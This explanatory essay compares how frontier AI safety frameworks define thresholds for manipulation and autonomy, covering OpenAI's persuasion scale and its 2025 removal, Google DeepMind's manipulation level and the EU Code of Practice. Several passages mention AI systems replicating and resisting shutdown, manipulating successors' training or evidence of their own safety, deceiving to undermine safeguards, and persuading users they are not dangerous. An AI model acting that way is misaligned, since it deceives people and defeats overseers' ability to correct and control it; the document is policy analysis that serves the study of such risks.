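# How frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for AI manipulation and AI autonomy

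## What is a capability threshold, and what does it mean to define one by a harm?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has one of them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

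These promises were voluntary at first, but some now have legal backing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to set measurable risk tiers, which they must define at least partly by what a model can do.

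Developers revise their frameworks often. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been at version 2 since April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations.

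Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer must assess a model further or add safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes this approach as a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer applies stricter protections if a model exceeds a certain level. The approach suits risks that do not exist when the developer writes the policy but could appear quickly afterwards. The capabilities that developers name most often are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks and automating AI research. Some add autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running without human help, and some add large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

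### From a threat model to a safeguard

A threshold is usually based on what developers call a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular harm, and through whom. Biological weapons give the clearest example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on the "novice", someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical agent. The company divides the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that helped novices complete the stages where they now fail would make terror attacks more likely and more frequent.

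OpenAI derives a threshold from this account and calls it High. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI measures the added help against a baseline, the situation without the AI model. Using 2021 sets that baseline before capable chatbots were in general use.

Nobody can test the threshold directly, because that would mean having novices make weapons. OpenAI therefore runs proxy evaluations, tests whose scores stand in for the capability. Some cover troubleshooting laboratory steps. For each automated test, the company chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Slower work can follow, such as laboratory studies or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

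The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then reads the results and makes a finding, which is a human judgement that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence is too weak to say. The group may weigh the quality of the tests as well as the scores, and it makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A finding can affect the company's work before it is firm. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet Critical, OpenAI's highest threshold, for cyberattacks. That evidence added urgency to the company's work on safeguards.

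For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires security controls and protections against misuse before outside release. It may train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users do, or give access only to people it trusts. At the Critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development.

Google also works backward from the harm to the capability. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It sets an earlier alert threshold so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between assessments.

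### Four ways to draw the line

A developer can put the line at several points along this chain. The simplest choice is a test score. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic set its 2023 line for early signs of autonomous replication at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks in an appendix. xAI and Magic also relied heavily on benchmark scores in the frameworks that METR compared in 2025. A score is easy to check because anyone who has the test can run it. This comes close to meeting a standard in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a line. But evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it means anything outside the test.

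A model's high benchmark score may be a poor guide to how much it helps novices in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet. The others also had the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Such models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks at the time, but 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

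Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The models are well over a year old, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do today. It is still useful as an illustration that a model's high score may not translate into useful help.

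The trial measured how much a model helps a particular kind of person relative to a baseline, which is also the quantity in OpenAI's biological threshold. A threshold of this type is much closer to the harm than a benchmark is, and an experimenter can in principle check it by giving the model to some people and withholding it from others. But the experiment is slow. Anthropic, which supported a wet-lab trial in a domain of concern for its own models, found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The choice of baseline is also disputable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline rises with every release, each model adds only a little risk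 over it while the total keeps growing.

Other thresholds are defined by an effect observed in the world. For example, one of OpenAI's two criteria for the Critical level of AI self-improvement is met when the model brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and the pace holds for several months. The developer can measure this directly, without a proxy, from records it already has. Outsiders mostly lack those records, and even the developer has to work out how much of the speed-up came from the model and how much from new staff or extra chips. A bigger problem is that the effect can be observed only after it has happened. OpenAI calls this criterion a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one. A threshold based only on the observed effect would be useless for biological weapons, because the harm would already have occurred.

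Finally, a developer can define the threshold by expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Google came close to this in version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes. That version set the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at help that produces additional "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. This wording comes closest to the developer's actual concern, but it is also the hardest to check, because testing a model can't show how many people want to do harm, whether they will get access, or how well the authorities will respond.

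Developers mix these approaches. Google's wording combined the help a model gives with expected harm. OpenAI defines a threshold by the help a model gives and treats test scores as evidence of whether a model has reached it.

A threat-anchored threshold is one that the developer defines by the serious harm the capability would enable, not by a test score. The term covers two kinds of threshold, and the difference matters for any comparison. A developer may use the harm only to decide where to set the threshold, and then describe it as a set of abilities without specifying an amount of harm, as Google does with its minimal set of capabilities. Or the developer may state the threshold itself as an amount of harm.

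### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In the paper's example, a risk threshold might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries use specific figures. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

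Two models with the same abilities can carry quite different risks, because risk also depends heavily on how many malicious people can use the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Capability thresholds leave out most of these factors. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was.

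Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds partly because such thresholds can express different risks in the same unit. A developer can limit the risks from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in terms of expected deaths or dollars of damage, so it can set both limits at the same level and divide its safety effort consistently. If it sets capability thresholds without such estimates, those thresholds may end up at different levels of risk by accident. Koessler and colleagues give autonomy and persuasion as an example of capabilities where this might happen.

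The main objection to risk thresholds is that risk estimates are very unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from and because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and somebody has to decide how many expected deaths are acceptable in return for which benefits. Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would first set the acceptable risk, then trace the paths from capability to harm, and then find the capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. The developer would base decisions on that capability threshold, since testers can measure capability more reliably than they can estimate risk.

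Developers have since traced paths to harm more readily than they have put numbers on the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 10% for expressing risk tolerance as scenarios with probabilities. OpenAI quantifies severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no figure for how probable such harm may be. Google treats a model below all its capability levels as an acceptable risk. For a model above one of those levels, it considers factors such as how well the mitigations work, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Ziosi and colleagues still list how to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to harm as an open problem.

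Anthropic has partly moved towards judging risk as a whole. In February 2026 it reported that fixed capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess capabilities, threat models and safeguards together. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, relay another reason for the change: under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. They welcome the reports but point out that the company still largely evaluates itself. The new policy keeps capability thresholds, but attaches weaker commitments to some of them.

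### Shifts in opinion and lengths of task

Suppose someone wants to know whether AI models will become dangerously good at manipulation before they become dangerously autonomous. Researchers measure the two capabilities in different units. Persuasion researchers typically ask people for their views before and after they talk with a model or read its arguments, and report how much those views changed.

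Autonomy researchers often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then predicts the task length at which a model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, the time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

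These quantities have no common scale, so a large shift in opinion can't be ranked above or below a ten-hour programming task. More precise studies of either one would not make them comparable.

If the thresholds for manipulation and autonomy each mark the point at which a model could enable severe harm, they seem to lie on a single scale, provided "severe harm" means the same amount of harm in both cases. One could then ask which threshold a model reaches first. But a threshold that marks where a harm becomes possible doesn't specify how probable the harm is, so two thresholds defined by the same catastrophe could still represent very different risks.

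## At what point do developers call a model's power to manipulate critical?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a definition of dangerously persuasive AI. OpenAI's December 2023 definition compared a model's persuasiveness with that of people and their writing. Google DeepMind's September 2025 definition combines a model's ability to change minds with the harm that would follow. The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice defines the risk but leaves each company to set its own threshold.

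### OpenAI's persuasion scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion meant convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, through fixed content such as an article or through a conversation. It also included deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away information or access.

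OpenAI graded models by the quality of human persuasion they could match at little cost. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people a lot of effort, as in a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any amount of content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
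| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
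| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. If the model still scored High, OpenAI could continue developing it but not release it, and if it still scored Critical, OpenAI had to stop developing it.

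The two lower levels are fairly easy to test. An experimenter can randomly assign people to read either the model's article or a newspaper op-ed, and compare how far their views move. The experimenter still has to choose the op-ed and decide how close the two effects must be to count as comparable, but persuasion researchers often run experiments like this.

The High level is much harder to test for. OpenAI didn't explain what a country-wide change agent is. The most natural reading is someone like the leader of a national movement, whose influence comes partly from fame, organisation and press coverage. A model's text has none of these advantages, and no experiment can separate their effect from that of the leader's words. OpenAI asked for effectiveness that was "empirically comparable", but it's unclear how the comparison would be made. Its stated reason for the level doesn't help much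 either, since it begins by saying that such a model would have a risk profile similar to a country-wide change agent's.

The Critical threshold does not compare the model with humans. A tester would need to find that the model can get nearly all kinds of people to do things that are bad for them, not just to agree with it. Researchers might approximate this with a game in which the model tries to talk participants out of their winnings. They couldn't ethically go much further, and a model that wins a few dollars from volunteers might still fail with an official trained to guard secrets.

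As the levels rise, OpenAI's scale measures first the effect of a piece of writing, then a person's effect on a country, and finally a success rate across the population. OpenAI called the levels speculative and expected to refine them, but it stopped tracking the category in April 2025 without doing so.

OpenAI discusses harm throughout its reasons for the levels but doesn't include it in the definitions. A tester applying the definitions wouldn't have to estimate how many people might misuse the model or what damage they would do.

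### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the level builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities enable it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and reasonably result in additional expected harm at severe scale.

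Google kept this wording in version 3.1, along with the label "exploratory" and a warning that the level may change substantially because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for models that could do significant but less than severe harm. Google set TCLs for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It set none for manipulation, so the framework has no manipulation level below severe harm.

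Google places the CCL in its misuse category, which covers people using a model to harm others. The framework's misalignment provisions would cover a model that began manipulating its users for its own purposes.

Google's glossary doesn't define the key phrases in this threshold, and the framework doesn't attach numbers to them, so a tester has to start from their ordinary meaning.

"Systematically" suggests an effect that the model can produce repeatedly, so a single user who empties a savings account after talking to a chatbot would not be enough. The tester would have to show the effect in a randomised experiment with many participants and preferably several topics. Google DeepMind (2026) published such a design, in which researchers measure participants' attitudes, randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to a model with explicit or non-explicit steering, and then measure attitudes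 again and observe behaviour. Even if the effect is repeatable, the average across participants could be the same whether the model influences most people a little or only a vulnerable minority a great deal, but the harm would probably be very different.

"Substantially" refers to the size of the change. A tester would need to set a minimum size before seeing the results, because almost any effect becomes statistically detectable in a large enough sample. The tester would also have to decide how long the change must last. A shift that fades within a week might still matter if there is a vote the next day, but it would matter much less if the concern is someone's long-term political loyalties. And because Google wrote "beliefs and behavior", a change in stated opinion seems insufficient. Participants would also have to act differently, such as by donating money or signing a petition.

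The word "manipulative" adds a further condition, because a good teacher also changes beliefs systematically and substantially. Testers presumably have to examine how the model changed people's minds and distinguish deception or pressure from sound argument. OpenAI's scale didn't require this distinction because it covered all persuasion.

The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" limits the threshold to settings where changing someone's mind can do serious damage. Elections, medical decisions and bank runs would be obvious candidates, but Google's framework contains no list. A tester would first need one, and would then have to argue that the experiment resembled the real setting. Because researchers can't manipulate voters in a real election, they have to use policy questions or small sums of money, where participants may be easy to persuade because little depends on their answers. Experiments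 could also understate a model's power, since a volunteer in a short study may be harder to influence than a lonely person who has confided in a chatbot for months.

The phrase "over the course of interactions with the model" suggests that Google's threshold concerns conversations. Testers would need exchanges of several turns, and ideally repeated sessions, since a model might have much more influence over many conversations than in one message. The phrase also makes the threshold narrower than OpenAI's scale, which explicitly covered static content. If a propagandist has a model write a thousand articles, the readers never interact with the model, so it's doubtful whether their changed opinions would count.

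An experiment can supply evidence on the parts of the threshold discussed so far, but it can't establish "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on the world outside the laboratory. As in Google's threshold for weapons, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Because that baseline is fixed, a large total increase in risk is still counted even if it comes from many small improvements. Google considers rivals' models later, when it decides whether to release its own. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that releasing its model adds little risk.

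Deciding whether harm is "expected" requires an estimate of its probability, with the same unknowns about misusers and society's response as for biological weapons. Deciding whether it is "severe" is also hard for manipulation, because it is unclear what unit to measure the harm in. Deaths and dollars are natural measures of a biological attack, but there is no agreed measure of the harm done when manipulation changes who wins an election. "Reasonably" presumably means that a sensible person would foresee the harm, and that Google need not wait for it to occur.

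Much therefore depends on the company's own judgement. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the April update overall but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies strongly to manipulation, because two careful evaluators could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level.

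If Google finds that a model has reached this threshold, it must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google releases the model externally. For misuse risks such as manipulation, Google doesn't require these deployment safeguards for further development or internal use. OpenAI's 2023 rules were stricter here, because they barred further development of any model that remained at Critical.

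### The European definition

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large numbers of people or individuals who make high-stakes decisions.

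The Code's definition is broader than Google's. A change in either beliefs or behaviour is enough, whereas Google's wording joins the two with "and". Multi-turn conversation is a particular concern but not a requirement, so mass-produced articles clearly fall within the definition. It also covers manipulating a single minister or central banker, if that person's decisions matter enough. The Code gives special weight to influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect, which helps to separate manipulation from ordinary argument. It mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, but sets no minimum amount of harm.

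It doesn't set a threshold either. Each signatory has to write its own and apply it, at least before putting a new model on the market. The signatory first develops scenarios in which its model is used for manipulation. It gathers outside information, such as research literature and incident records, and runs evaluations that are at least state of the art. It then models the paths to harm and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a verbal rating such as "moderate".

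The company compares the result with its "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for capability thresholds and similar levels. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. A company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks it identifies on its own. The Code doesn't allow that exception for the four specified risks, so a signatory can't omit a manipulation tier on the grounds that manipulation is hard to measure. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

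Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must do this for both manipulation and loss of control, which the Code links to self-replication and self-improvement, but each company defines its own tiers. A taskforce of signatories has discussed how to combine companies' forecasts and identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

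### Which developers have a threshold

Google DeepMind is unusual in having a manipulation threshold in its main framework. OpenAI had one until April 2025 and addressed manipulation again in a separate governance document in 2026.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets four thresholds, none of which concerns manipulation of the public. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one covers automated research. The policy addresses manipulation only as a means to something else. For example, the threshold for misaligned systems covers the risk that an AI system inside a company could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about its own safety. A developer's argument that its models are safe would probably include evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive or manipulate users.

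Anthropic explains the policy's narrow scope in general terms. It wants the policy to focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, which it describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and it covers wider legal obligations in other documents. One of these is its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in response to California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments lists harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses under that framework, which is separate from the policy that contains its own catastrophic-risk thresholds.

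The frameworks that Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published in 2025 focused on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and some also covered autonomy, AI research or loss of control. None of the four set a threshold for manipulation.

The Code partly fills these gaps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. All six must therefore define a manipulation tier, even if their main framework omits it. Meta declined to sign. Signatories must show the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks, so the regulator may see a manipulation tier in more detail than the public does.

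### A close election under both definitions

Suppose ten million people are about to vote, and one of two candidates is behind by 49.5% to 50.5%, or 100,000 votes. A group that supports this candidate wants to use an AI model to talk to voters. In experiments, the model wins over a net three of every hundred people it talks to.

Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, so the group needs just over 50,000 switches, or about 1.7 million conversations. At 20 minutes per conversation, human canvassers would need roughly 560,000 hours, or about 300 people working full time for a year. The model could hold the same conversations in days at little cost, if the group could get that many voters to talk to it.

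On OpenAI's 2023 scale, this model is far from Critical, because on balance it leaves 97 of every hundred people unmoved. If an ordinary person talking to voters would also win over about three in a hundred, the model fits the definition of Medium, and OpenAI could have released it. The number of conversations isn't part of the definition. OpenAI did consider scale, since its reason for the Medium level compares the model to a large and very cheap workforce, but it judged that risk tolerable. The definition of High requires the persuasiveness of a country-wide change agent, and a model could swing this election without it. A reader could still argue for High, because OpenAI's reason for that level mentions dramatic effects on elections.

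Under Google's definition, the same model might well reach the critical level. The effect is systematic if it holds up across different groups of voters. An election is surely a high-stakes context, and the persuasion happens in conversation. It is less clear whether the change is substantial, because three in a hundred is a small effect on a group of individuals but large enough to change who governs. The tester would also have to look at how the model persuades voters. Many people would call it campaigning if the model gives voters accurate information that they find relevant, but it is manipulating them if it invents a scandal or exploits what it has learned about each voter's fears.

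The rest is an estimate of harm. The group might never reach 1.7 million voters. Journalists might expose the operation, or the opposing side might use a similar model and cancel much of the effect. Someone also has to decide whether the wrong candidate's victory is a severe harm, and how much worse the prospect is than it would be without generative AI, when the group could still have hired the 300 canvassers. A different answer to any of these questions could change whether the model crosses the threshold, even though everyone accepts the figure of three in a hundred.

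Suppose the candidate is behind by ten points instead of one. The group now needs 500,000 voters to switch, which would take nearly 17 million conversations, more than the number of voters. The model is as persuasive as before, so its place on OpenAI's scale is the same. But it can no longer change the result of this election, which removes most of the expected harm. Google could average over all the elections in which someone might use the model, but the level would then depend partly on how often elections are close, which no test of the model can measure.

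## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion in 2025, and has the category returned?

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after the first. In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had said it was working on a revision to refine the risk thresholds. Version 2 also dropped persuasion, one of the four original categories, and split another, model autonomy, into parts with very different obligations.

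### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now sorts dangerous capabilities into two groups. For a Tracked Category, it sets thresholds, tests covered models against them before release, and must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. For a Research Category, it sets no thresholds but promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework.

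OpenAI kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as Tracked Categories and added AI self-improvement, which had been part of model autonomy. The rest of model autonomy became two Research Categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without a person directing it. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to replicate, resist shutdown, and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and left persuasion off both lists.

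OpenAI split model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and replication. It tracks self-improvement because it considers a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", and because the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two. It considered the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature for tracking, but said that both could qualify later.

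OpenAI was vaguer about persuasion. It wrote that many of the problems need solutions at the level of society, and that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm. It concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criterion they fail. The mention of severe harm suggests that it was severity, as does a remark by Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. She said that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not the whole of OpenAI's safety work.

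According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion instead through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, the highest level that the 2023 rules allowed for release. Keeping the category would have required nothing extra of a model at Medium, because OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels in every category, saying they had played no part in its decisions. Removing persuasion matters for any later model that reaches High, because OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards were good enough before releasing it. The framework no longer requires OpenAI to find out whether a model is that persuasive.

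### Persuasion, self-improvement and replication under the five criteria

A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. OpenAI based them partly on Meta's framework.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm |
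| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists |

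OpenAI didn't show how it applied these criteria to persuasion, but they are specific enough for a reader to try.

The plausibility criterion is easy to meet. OpenAI described a path from persuasion to severe harm in 2023, when it called a Critical model a weapon for controlling states. Other paths are easy to imagine, such as a campaign that incites one ethnic group to attack another. These paths are hard to predict because they depend on the choices of many people, but the criterion doesn't require predictability. The path for self-improvement is no more definite. In that path, AI speeds up AI research, new capabilities arrive faster than OpenAI can assess and control them, and some severe harm follows. OpenAI calls the possible consequences "hard-to-predict" and doesn't specify what the uncontrolled system would do.

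For replication, OpenAI added the unusual requirement that the model be able to cause severe harm without using any capability from the Tracked Categories. That rules out advanced hacking and biological weapons, so the harm would probably come largely from fraud, extortion and theft by deception. A replicating model would need to be good at manipulating people to commit many of these crimes.

The risk from persuasion is hard to measure. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts opinions, and OpenAI had been grading its models on persuasion, but it's doubtful whether such scores closely track the potential for thousands of deaths. The risk from self-improvement is easier to measure, though perhaps not by as much as it seems. A test can show how well a model does research engineering, and company records can show how fast research is moving, but neither measures whether oversight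 keeps up, which also affects the potential for severe harm. Testers can break replication into steps and test each one. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz cited RepliBench, a replication benchmark released the same week, as evidence that models were already close to being able to replicate themselves.

Whether persuasion meets the severity criterion depends on whether OpenAI counts indirect harm. Changing people's political opinions would lead to deaths only indirectly, for example if a government that won power through manipulation started a war, or if the targets of incitement took up weapons. Faster AI research would also cause deaths only indirectly, through what later systems did or enabled. Self-improvement should therefore meet the criterion only if OpenAI counts indirect harm, in which case a sufficiently persuasive model should meet it too.

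The criterion requires only a plausible threat model and sets no minimum probability. Persuasion could therefore meet it even though its indirect path to severe harm may be less probable, since that path depends on a series of human decisions that could each go differently. Replication meets the criterion automatically because OpenAI wrote severe harm into the definition of the capability, but it is unclear whether a model could do everything the definition requires.

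Persuasion can meet the "net new" criterion even though propaganda and election interference are old, because an old harm counts as new if AI makes it possible at a greater scale, at a lower cost or for a different actor. In the close election described earlier, for example, the model does the work of hundreds of canvassers at little cost. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to cyberattacks, where its High threshold covers models that automate and scale up "the volume of existing cyberattacks". Self-improvement and replication are new in a stronger sense. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but they couldn't earn money or devise new ways to survive.

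The last criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet. Opinions usually change over weeks or months, opponents can answer false claims, and voters can remove a government they regret electing. But some harms from persuasion would be faster, such as a bank run or a massacre. Others might be hard to reverse, since a leader who wins through manipulation may not hold another fair election.

Self-improvement isn't instantaneous either, since OpenAI's lagging indicator for it requires several months of faster progress. OpenAI includes it as "potentially irremediable", although the criterion refers to harms that are inevitable because no remedy is feasible. If potential irremediability is enough, persuasion arguably meets the criterion too, as does replication, since the developer might never find every copy of a model that had spread across the internet.

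Persuasion therefore meets the five criteria least well on measurability and on the speed or permanence of the harm. Neither weakness explains why OpenAI left it off the list of Research Categories, which is for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm, including those that nobody can yet measure rigorously. OpenAI listed nuclear weapons even though it can't fully study them outside a classified setting, and replication even though the threat model for it was immature. By the same standard, persuasion seems to belong there too.

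Some of what OpenAI used to call persuasion remains in other categories. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes social engineering when an attack requires it, and another Research Category, undermining safeguards, includes deception by the model. OpenAI still studies a model's ability to fool people as a step in an attack or a way around oversight, but it stopped treating the ability to change public opinion as a capability of concern under the framework.

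The framework is designed for risks that a developer can detect by testing a model and reduce by adding safeguards before release. OpenAI most likely stopped tracking persuasion because it concluded that this procedure doesn't work well for it. That is a reasonable reason, but it isn't one of the five criteria.

### Critics and defenders of the removal

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and had praised OpenAI for including persuasion in 2023, bases his argument on the old scale's Critical level, which describes a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. He doesn't believe society could cope with such a model, even if people knew about it in advance and tried to. He thinks OpenAI shouldn't leave society to deal with a model at the High level either, though he accepts that problems at the Medium level should be handled elsewhere.

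OpenAI and Mowshowitz disagree partly because the measures OpenAI names, such as labelling AI-generated content and investigating influence operations, respond to the kind of persuasion its models were already capable of, while Mowshowitz is worried about models that don't exist yet. He points out that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems.

He found only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees some sense in this requirement, because a developer has less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But this assumes that people will want to deal with it. Someone a model has persuaded may defend the new belief and resist attempts to reverse the damage. A model at the Critical level could also convince its users, and perhaps other AI systems, that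 it wasn't dangerously persuasive. A developer that waited for signs of harm might then not recognise them.

Nobody knows whether a model could become that persuasive, and some people may resist even the most skilful argument. But in 2025 it was equally uncertain whether a model could become a superhuman research scientist, and OpenAI kept that as a threshold. Mowshowitz's point about people who don't want a remedy also holds at lower levels of skill, since a manipulated majority doesn't have to include almost everyone.

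Mowshowitz also objected to the demotion of long-range autonomy and replication. He thinks a developer that defends only against threats it can describe in detail will miss the ones that matter. This objection would apply even if OpenAI had used its criteria consistently, because they would still exclude any danger if nobody had yet worked out how it could happen.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, quotes other critics. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living in authoritarian states. This is partly an objection to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A chatbot could ruin the lives of some vulnerable users and still cause total harm well below OpenAI's figures.

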